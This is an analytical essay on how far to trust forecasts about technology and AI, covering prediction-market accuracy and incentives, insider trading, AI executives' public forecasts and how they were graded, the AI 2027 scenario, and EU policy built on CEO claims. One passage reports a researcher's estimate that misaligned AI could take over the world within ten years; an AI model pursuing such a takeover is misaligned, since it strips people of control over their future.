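Much of the exchanges' reputation comes from the 2024 US election. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), even the least accurate market forecast of the national race beat the best model built on polls. Kalshi also beat all the poll-based models in the state and Senate races. Its contracts on individual House districts were the exception. They ran for only six days and attracted little money, and their accuracy suffered. Many technology contracts are more like these House contracts than the presidential ones.

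One election is also a small sample, because polling errors in different states tend to go the same way. Researchers at Vanderbilt were more critical of the 2024 markets. Kalshi's head of media relations told DL News that the researchers' method "completely misunderstands prediction markets".

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions provide a longer series. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) conclude that Kalshi's prices are a valuable benchmark for economic forecasts, and Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) reports that Kalshi had a "perfect forecast record" on the day before rate decisions. According to Fortune (2026), much of Kalshi's advantage over other forecasters came from one meeting in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by more than many expected.

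In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Polymarket with superforecasters on 25 meetings of four central banks. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which benefits when superforecasters do well, but unlike Kalshi's comparison, this one uses the same questions on the same days.

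### What is known about technology and AI contracts

Technology accounts for a small share of prediction market trading. Sports, politics and crypto made up 92.4% of Polymarket's dollar volume between January 2024 and March 2026, according to Mancino and colleagues. Le's analysis has no technology category, but *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades, includes one. The table shows what buyers of contracts priced under 10 cents would have earned by holding them until the outcome.

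| Category | Share of money spent | Return on long shots, each market counted equally | Return on long shots, each dollar counted equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | 36.8% | +2.4% | +18.1% |
| Politics | 28.5% | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | 25.2% | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Technology | 1.1% | −20.7% | −18.9% |

Technology resembles politics and crypto more than sports, where the gains could be due to chance. The second technology figure could also be due to chance, because a few large bets dominate it. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 20% on average, the events happen 4% of the time, so the price is off by only one percentage point as a forecast. The result also depends on the weighting, since long shots across all categories made money when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave equal weight to each group of related contracts.

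These figures cover only the cheapest contracts, and none of the studies reports calibration for AI questions such as model releases. The monthly "best AI model" markets are the closest thing to a regular series of AI questions. They settle on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Polymarket asks which company will rank first, and Kalshi asks which model will.

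DeFi Rate lists the winners from August 2025 to October 2026. Google won the first six months, Anthropic the next eight, and Google the last. Always predicting the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14, so a market has to be very accurate to improve on that rule. The October price was informative because it favored Google when the rule would have picked Anthropic, although by then traders had had nearly two weeks to watch the leaderboard.

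Fifteen months of results with two winners are too few to test calibration. Interest is also fading, as Polymarket's volume on the question fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026. DeFi Rate advertises sign-up bonuses for the exchanges, so it has a reason to keep readers interested in such markets.

Kalshi's version shows how the wording of a contract can mislead. In July, September and October 2026, every contract it listed for the month settled No because the winning model wasn't listed. A reader who saw one listed model priced well above the others might have taken it for the likely winner.

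A similar gap appears in a Kalshi contract on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking on 31 December 2026. In August, traders priced Anthropic near 60 cents, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35.0%, OpenAI 36.7% and companies that Kalshi hadn't listed 9.5%. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had no bids.

### Markets inside companies

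Employees often know more than outside traders about whether a product will be late. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examined internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm, identified in a draft as Koch Industries (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013). The questions included sales, launch dates and demand for product features (Marginal Revolution, *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well*, 2015). Although the markets had few traders, weak rewards and participants with a personal interest in the outcome, they improved on the firms' expert forecasts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. A 25% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 13% smaller.

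Google's internal prediction market was also too optimistic. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising, and that new employees were among the optimistic traders. Employees who sat within a few feet of one another made similar trades. None of these traders was selling forecasts, so optimistic bias about a company's technology can arise even when forecasters have no customers to impress.

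Yet such markets stayed rare. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports a comment in which Robin Hanson pointed out that the firms in the study had stopped running theirs.

Hanson, the economist who doubted that patrons want pundits tested, argues that managers don't want the information these markets provide. Suppose a manager has promised a launch by June, and a staff prediction market puts the chance of meeting that date at 20%. If the launch is late, the manager can't claim that nobody saw it coming, and may look dishonest for having promised it. In *Prediction Market Quotes*, on Overcoming Bias, he quotes a management expert who compares these markets to an "irritating precocious young child, entirely unfiltered socially". Managers who buy analysts' forecasts as cover would have little use for a market that exposes them to blame.

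Prediction markets inside companies also face more ordinary obstacles, namely the work of running them, thin participation and secrecy. Somebody has to write resolvable questions, settle them and persuade busy colleagues to trade for small prizes, and few employees know anything about a given project. Opening a market on a secret product reveals it to the whole staff. Hanson (2007) adds in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that insider-trading rules may discourage these markets. At a listed company, a price that reveals next quarter's sales could make everyone who sees it an insider.

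Companies buy software that forecasts sales and supply problems, and some of it predicts project deadlines and staff departures, which managers are supposed to foresee themselves. This suggests that companies don't avoid uncomfortable forecasts in general. Unlike a prediction market, the software also needs no volunteers, so its success fits the ordinary explanations better than Hanson's.

Google had started another internal prediction market by the time Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland published their review, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021). The market's founder describes its problems in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, published in Asterisk. Traders forecast whether Google would add language models to Gmail by spring 2023, but executives wanted to know whether Microsoft would add them to Outlook. Acting on forecasts of internal progress means dealing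 with office politics, as Hanson would expect, but forecasts about a competitor embarrass nobody at the company. If Hanson is right, markets about competitors should be the ones that survive.

### What the exchanges are paid for

Unlike traders, who profit from accuracy, exchanges profit from trading. Under Kalshi's old formula, each dollar that a taker spent on 5-cent contracts brought in about 6.7 cents in fees, compared with about 0.35 cents for 95-cent contracts. Kalshi therefore earned the most per dollar on low-priced contracts, which lost buyers the most money. Fortune, citing a venture capital firm, put annualized trading volume at $40 billion to $50 billion, up from $300 million.

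An exchange also has no reason to offer a useful question that nobody wants to bet on. A hospital might value a market on when regulators will approve an AI diagnostic tool, but a market on a football match brings in far more fees.

Publicity brings in traders too. In January 2026, Dow Jones announced that it would show Polymarket's odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told *60 Minutes* that the site was "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Karvetski's comparison contradicts that claim for central banks.

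Other outlets repeat prices without any formal deal. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted a 6% chance that "the AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St. wrote in *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) that the figure "carries weight because it reflects actual dollars at risk". It didn't say how much money was at risk or what would count as a burst. The World Economic Forum treated Gartner's metaverse forecast in much the same way, though a prediction market at least has published rules and a result.

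Exchanges defend missed forecasts by pointing out that unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. In August 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a candidate named Hong a 95% chance of winning a Wisconsin election, but Hong lost. One of Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%", according to Fortune (2026). The reply is correct. Because Kalshi publishes its prices and outcomes, outsiders can check whether its 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time. They can't do the same for Gartner forecasts that say something "will" happen, because those give no probability.

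Kalshi has a commercial reason to invite such checks. It wants hedge funds and banks as customers, and Hoffman argues that these firms will use the most accurate source of probabilities. In December 2025 it set up a research arm that gives academics access to internal data, according to Kalshi (2025). A smaller competitor, Hypermind, also advertises its record. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets over 12 years. These companies choose which measures to publish, as Polymarket did with its 90.4% figure, but they compete on accuracy more than analyst firms do. That competition is strongest for interest rates and inflation, where professional investors would pay for more accurate probabilities, and there is little sign of it for technology.

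Insider trading complicates the question of accuracy, because someone who already knows the answer can make a price more accurate. US prosecutors have charged a Google security engineer with making more than $1 million on Polymarket from inside information, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). The engineer allegedly used unpublished search data to bet on who would appear in Google's annual list of top searches, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). Kalshi now asks some traders in sensitive markets to disclose where they work.

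Technology contracts are especially exposed to insider trading, because hundreds of employees may know a release date or an unpublished test score. Outsiders who suspect they are trading against insiders will demand better prices or stay away, which thins the market. Insiders who trade only in the last hours also give little warning to people who use the prices as forecasts. In Fan and colleagues' data, a small group of large accounts made most of the profit from betting on dates, but their trades didn't help predict whether an event would happen within days once the current price was taken into account.

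## Forecasts of AI progress and the people who act on them

A prediction-market exchange earns its fees whichever way a question resolves, while the head of an AI company benefits when people expect AI to improve quickly, because that expectation influences investors, customers and job applicants. But company leaders also see unreleased models and internal data, so listeners have reasons both to doubt their forecasts and to take them seriously.

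### Seven forecasts from AI companies

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor collected dozens of public forecasts about AI and graded those due in 2025. The table below includes four forecasts from that list. A large AI company or its leader made each one, and by 5 December 2026 its deadline had passed or its outcome was clear. Three more forecasts meet the same criteria but come from other reports: the second half of a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; OpenAI's target of an automated "research intern"; and Elon Musk's forecast about Tesla's driverless taxis.

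Several people and companies have assessed how these forecasts turned out. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, checks Amodei's claim about code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives later figures. Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) covers the robotaxis, and OpenAI graded its own target in *Research acceleration* (2026).

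| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk: AI "smarter than any single human" | 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly false | Taylor |
| Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | September 2025 | False; about 50% at Anthropic | Redwood Research |
| Amodei: AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2025 | March 2026 | "May" rules nothing out; over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Anthropic |
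| Mark Zuckerberg: AI writes "most of the code" for some of Meta's AI work | April 2025 | October 2026 | Open; depends on Meta's internal figures | None |
| Musk: Tesla taxis for "half the population of the U.S." | July 2025 | End of 2025 | False | Reuters |
| OpenAI: an automated "research intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2025 | 2026 | True, and much too cautious | Published proofs |

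Three forecasts failed, two came true and two remain unsettled. These are too few to give a hit rate for the industry, and Taylor calls the list a convenience sample. People who make notable short-term forecasts also tend to have high expectations of AI. Musk's forecast that digital superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure" is not in the table because its deadline is nearly four weeks away.

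Extending the rule to ordinary employees would add a qualified success. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast that models would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. According to Anthropic, its Claude Opus 4.6 model managed tasks that take a person 12 hours, but that measure requires success only half the time. In April 2026, the tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time were about three hours long.

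### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported this as 90% of all the code produced. Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that the industry had not yet reached that level. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and its answer began with an F.

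Amodei defended the forecast in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. He said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held "on many teams" but not uniformly. Greenblatt concluded that a minority of teams had reached 90%, while the company average was about 50% of the code engineers merged into shared projects. Including single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but Greenblatt doubts most listeners had those in mind.

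Greenblatt reads "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. On that reading, Amodei's Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. Greenblatt, who had expected the forecast to fail, estimates that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning his forecast gave the actual result slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's did.

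Amodei's forecast looks better against the later figures. Before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code, say 3%. In October 2025, a forecast of no change would have been 47 points too low, and Amodei's forecast of 90% was 40 points too high. By May 2026, eight months after his deadline, the share was above 80%. His forecast was then within ten points of the actual share, while the no-change forecast was more than 77 points too low.

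Anthropic is a favorable place to test the claim because it builds the tool and its employees are keen to use it. An ordinary company that planned for 90% by September 2025 would have missed that figure by much more.

The forecast was also about AI's share of code, which matters less to employers than how much faster engineers work. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI removes nine tenths of that time, the week's work takes 64% as long, so the engineer is about 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

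Greenblatt advises readers to trust a company's formal documents more than its leaders' offhand remarks, because more people check the documents. He notes that Amodei has a reason to imply that the forecast came true and that AI is improving quickly. The formal figures also depend on what Anthropic counts. The Decoder (2026) reported that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic published the formal figures while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion and urging an industrywide pause in AI development. Rapid progress supports both the valuation and the call for a pause.

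### Targets that the forecaster can influence

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

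The evidence for this is substantial but comes entirely from OpenAI. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the research staff. As eWeek points out, that shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and excluded cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

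The definition allows for human intervention, since an intern works under direction. Someone who took "automated" to mean a system that works alone for days would conclude that the target was missed. Altman gave a date, but an outsider would also have needed a success rate and a limit on interventions to judge whether the target was met.

OpenAI could also direct money and staff toward its own target, so a company's forecast about itself is partly a plan. Musk's taxi forecast was a plan too, but it depended on regulators and public roads. In July 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would "probably" offer driverless rides to half the US population by the end of the year. Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025) quotes his next sentence, which called this "at least our goal", subject to regulatory approval.

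Reuters reported that by July 2026 Tesla had expanded from Austin to only a handful of other cities in Texas and Florida, and that its executives had become more guarded. About a sixth of Americans live in those two states, so even complete coverage of both would have reached far less than half the country's population. The hedges make the statement less dishonest, but they did not help an investor who treated it as a forecast.

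### A scenario whose authors graded it

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming early in 2027 and far surpass human abilities by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the project, and the superforecaster Eli Lifland also contributed to the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* cites Kokotajlo's good forecasting record, including a blog post about the years to 2026 that later read like a garbled but reasonable history. Scott Alexander, who wrote that introduction, also helped write the scenario, so his praise is not neutral.

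The forecasters sell no AI products, but a dramatic scenario brings them attention and influence. They published probabilities alongside it. In Taylor's summary, their rough median date for an AI that codes better than the best engineers was 2028, about a year later than the story and its title suggested. Many more people will have seen the title than the probabilities, and detailed scenarios tend to seem likelier than they are, as Tetlock found when he asked experts about the breakup of Canada.

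*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the first nine months of the scenario with what happened. The table shows four of its measures.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
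| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on the coding test was already 72% when the forecasters made their prediction, and measured from there, it rose by only a fifth as much as they expected. For each number, the group divided the actual pace of progress by the pace in the scenario, so 1 means exactly on schedule. The overall figure was about 0.65, and the group later raised its estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9.

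The way the group reached 0.65 is a good sign. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 0.75, and the median 0.84. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where the scenario had done well, so the group averaged by category instead, which lowered the grade. Kurzweil's doubtful choices, by contrast, nearly all raised his score. The AI Futures Project also disclosed an error in a curve on its original graph of task lengths. Progress had been about on schedule against the corrected curve, but only two thirds as fast as the original curve showed.

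Forecasters who grade their own predictions can still grade them generously. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including one it admitted was easy because it was already true when the scenario came out.

The scenario faces a harder test at the end of 2026. Its pace implied that AI would by then complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. That length was three hours in April, and doubling every four months, the rate Anthropic reports for recent progress, would bring it to only 12 hours by December. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, has held up well. It was $55 billion a year for the leading company in 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, so the larger of the two had at least $50 billion.

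### Why a stake is not proof of error

Superforecasters, who had no AI products to sell, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Some people with a stake in AI forecast much better. Many people thought OpenAI was bold to forecast "very small discoveries" in 2026, but in September the company published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The *AI 2027* group's forecast of OpenAI's 2025 revenue was within about 10% of the actual figure, while respondents to a separate forecasting survey expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of their actual combined revenue.

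Company leaders may forecast well because they know more and control part of the outcome. Anthropic's leaders, for example, could see the share of the company's code written by AI rising and could encourage their engineers to raise it further. AI also improved unusually fast between 2024 and 2026, so anyone who habitually forecast rapid progress looked like a good forecaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare two early AI forecasts. The first comes from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. The leading experts wrote it to request funding, and their prediction of significant advances from a summer's work was wildly wrong. The second comes from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized the field from outside and was far more accurate about its difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues write that, by any reasonable standard, the Dartmouth forecast should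 have been the more reliable of the two.

A commercial stake mostly makes a forecast less informative. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will soon automate some task, and that an AI company's leader would predict this 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The leader's prediction should then raise the listener's estimate only to 34%. If a forecaster with nothing to sell would predict it 70% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, that forecaster's prediction should raise the estimate to 60%.

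The estimate should not fall in either case. Someone who hears an executive's prediction and concludes that the opposite is more likely has treated weak evidence for the prediction as strong evidence against it. The numbers here are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever a salesperson is even slightly more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false.

### People who sell doubt

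Skeptics have incentives too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is known for a newsletter and books that criticize claims about AI, and his readers presumably expect more criticism. Marcus forecast that no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded this as correct. It was a good forecast because it had a date and a threshold, so readers can check it without guessing at his motives.

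Other skeptical forecasts are harder to check. Marcus also forecast that domestic robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product", without saying how many sales would count as very little. François Chollet, an AI researcher, suggested, with a question mark, that the AI bubble would burst in 2026. He added that "What cannot go on forever eventually stops", a claim that no event could contradict.

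Skeptical forecasts also have an advantage when the deadline is short. Of the 12 forecasts that Taylor graded, ten expected rapid change, and none fully came true. Someone who had answered "no" every time would have had an excellent hit rate without knowing anything about AI. But hit rates don't show how close a failed forecast came to being right. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and earned a Brier score of 0.36. AI solved one about nine months after his deadline. Someone who had forecast that this was decades away would have scored better on that question, but their forecast would have been much less useful to a mathematics department.

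Taylor's own forecast was one of the two that expressed doubt about rapid progress. In 2023, Taylor guessed that language models would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle in 2025, and later marked the guess as false.

A forecaster's judgment is most convincing when it goes against their interests. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20% chance that misaligned AI will take over the world within ten years, and that society is badly unprepared. The claim that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code would have supported his case, but he rejected it. He also praised Amodei for making forecasts that people can check, and worried that criticism would lead executives to stop making them.

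### From a chief executive's remark to the EU budget

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that "some expect" AI models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). In May she presented a similar forecast as a shared expectation, saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

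The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request for the basis of this claim. The Commission's sources were statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. More than 70 scientists signed a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the remark. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than in older forecasts. A spokesperson added that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

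The critics were right to question the evidence, because the three chief executives are not independent sources. They all profit from enthusiasm about AI, and Huang sells chips to the other two companies. The critics had a weaker case for calling the forecast itself baseless. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to grade, but an AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, so the phrase fits 2026 better than it would fit an uneventful wait until 2050.

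Von der Leyen's argument for a more flexible budget didn't depend on the forecast being right. The EU had allocated 90% of its spending in advance and had flexible instruments worth less than 4%. If experts could move their forecast from 2050 to 2026 within one budget period, the EU had good reason to keep more money uncommitted. The natural disasters she mentioned in the same speech supported the same conclusion.

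Forecasts are riskier to act on when the investment is hard to reverse. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report that the European Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The EU also wants to triple its data center capacity in five to seven years. They warn about the demand for energy and water, noting that data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. They don't show that the forecast caused the expansion, which has other justifications. But a data center is hard to put to another use if demand doesn't appear, so an error in the forecast would cost far more than it would in a flexible budget.

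### Checking a forecast before acting on it

A buyer can't remove a forecaster's incentives, but can check the forecast in five steps:

1. **Restate the claim so that it can resolve.** In December 2026, Musk declared himself "99% confident" that Tesla's cars would drive themselves unsupervised everywhere on Earth next year, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. He grew more cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning one of Tesla's driverless Cybercabs. "Work" could mean that the software would cope if regulators allowed it, which nobody could check. A checkable version might ask whether, on 31 December 2027, members of the public in at least 20 countries can ride in a Tesla that nobody is supervising. Armstrong and colleagues advise choosing the most reasonable version of a claim, and neither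 weakening a favorite nor strengthening a rival's.
2. **Find the seller's past hit rate.** Include every forecast, not just the ones the seller advertises. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its whole record: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses in 69 forecasts. That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. It grades itself, but readers can look up each verdict.
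3. **Compare independent forecasts.** A panel of experts, a group of superforecasters, a market price and a simple extension of the trend are useful together only if they don't all repeat one announcement. On AI, superforecasters' estimates have tended to be too low, and on hydrogen and carbon capture too high.
4. **Ask what the seller gains.** The answer shows how much weight the seller's word can carry, and who should do the checking. It doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong. It also helps to ask whether the seller controls the outcome, and whether the claim appears in a formal document or came up in an interview.
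5. **Act on the range.** The independent estimates will disagree, so the useful question is whether the best decision changes between the lowest and the highest of them.

Deciding whether to act on a forecast requires a probability threshold. Suppose a vendor tells a company that AI agents "will" handle most of its customers' requests within two years. Preparing now costs $1 million and saves $4 million if this happens, but is wasted if it doesn't. If the probability is p, preparing is worth 4p − 1 million dollars on average, which is positive when p is above 25%. In general, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss avoided, which weather forecasters call the cost-loss rule.

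| Basis for the probability | Probability | Average result of preparing | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor's "will happen" | 100% | Gain of $3 million | Prepare |
| The vendor's past hit rate | 20% | Loss of $0.2 million | Don't prepare |
| An independent panel | 40% | Gain of $0.6 million | Prepare |

The vendor's record conflicts with its forecast, but this isn't conclusive because the hit rate comes from other questions, and the panel considered this one. The hit rate is also uncertain. If the 20% comes from two successes in ten forecasts, the vendor's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 51%. With 20 successes in 100, the range narrows to roughly 14% to 28%, which would be a much stronger reason to hold back.

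Weighting the two estimates equally gives 30%, so preparing gains the company $0.2 million on average. The company might raise the 30% a little because panels have underestimated AI. A panel that took its 40% from the vendor's press release would deserve less weight.

When estimates fall on both sides of 25%, running a small trial first is often better than either preparing fully now or not preparing. Suppose the company can spend $0.2 million on a trial now, wait until it is clear whether the agents work, and then spend another $0.9 million on preparation if they do. If the agents work, the company pays $1.1 million and saves $4 million, for a net gain of $2.9 million. If they don't, it loses only the $0.2 million. The trial is worth starting at any probability above about 6%, and it beats preparing fully now unless the probability is above about 89%. The trial is therefore the best choice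 under both the panel's estimate and the hit rate. Real trials give less certain answers and may finish too late to capture all the savings, so the range in which a trial is best will be narrower in practice.

The company should also check the $4 million saving, especially if the vendor supplied the figure. If the real saving is $2 million, the threshold for preparing in full doubles to 50%, which is above the panel's 40%. A vendor can be right that a technology will arrive and still be badly wrong about its value. Danish workers, for example, saved far less time with chatbots than the experiments had suggested.
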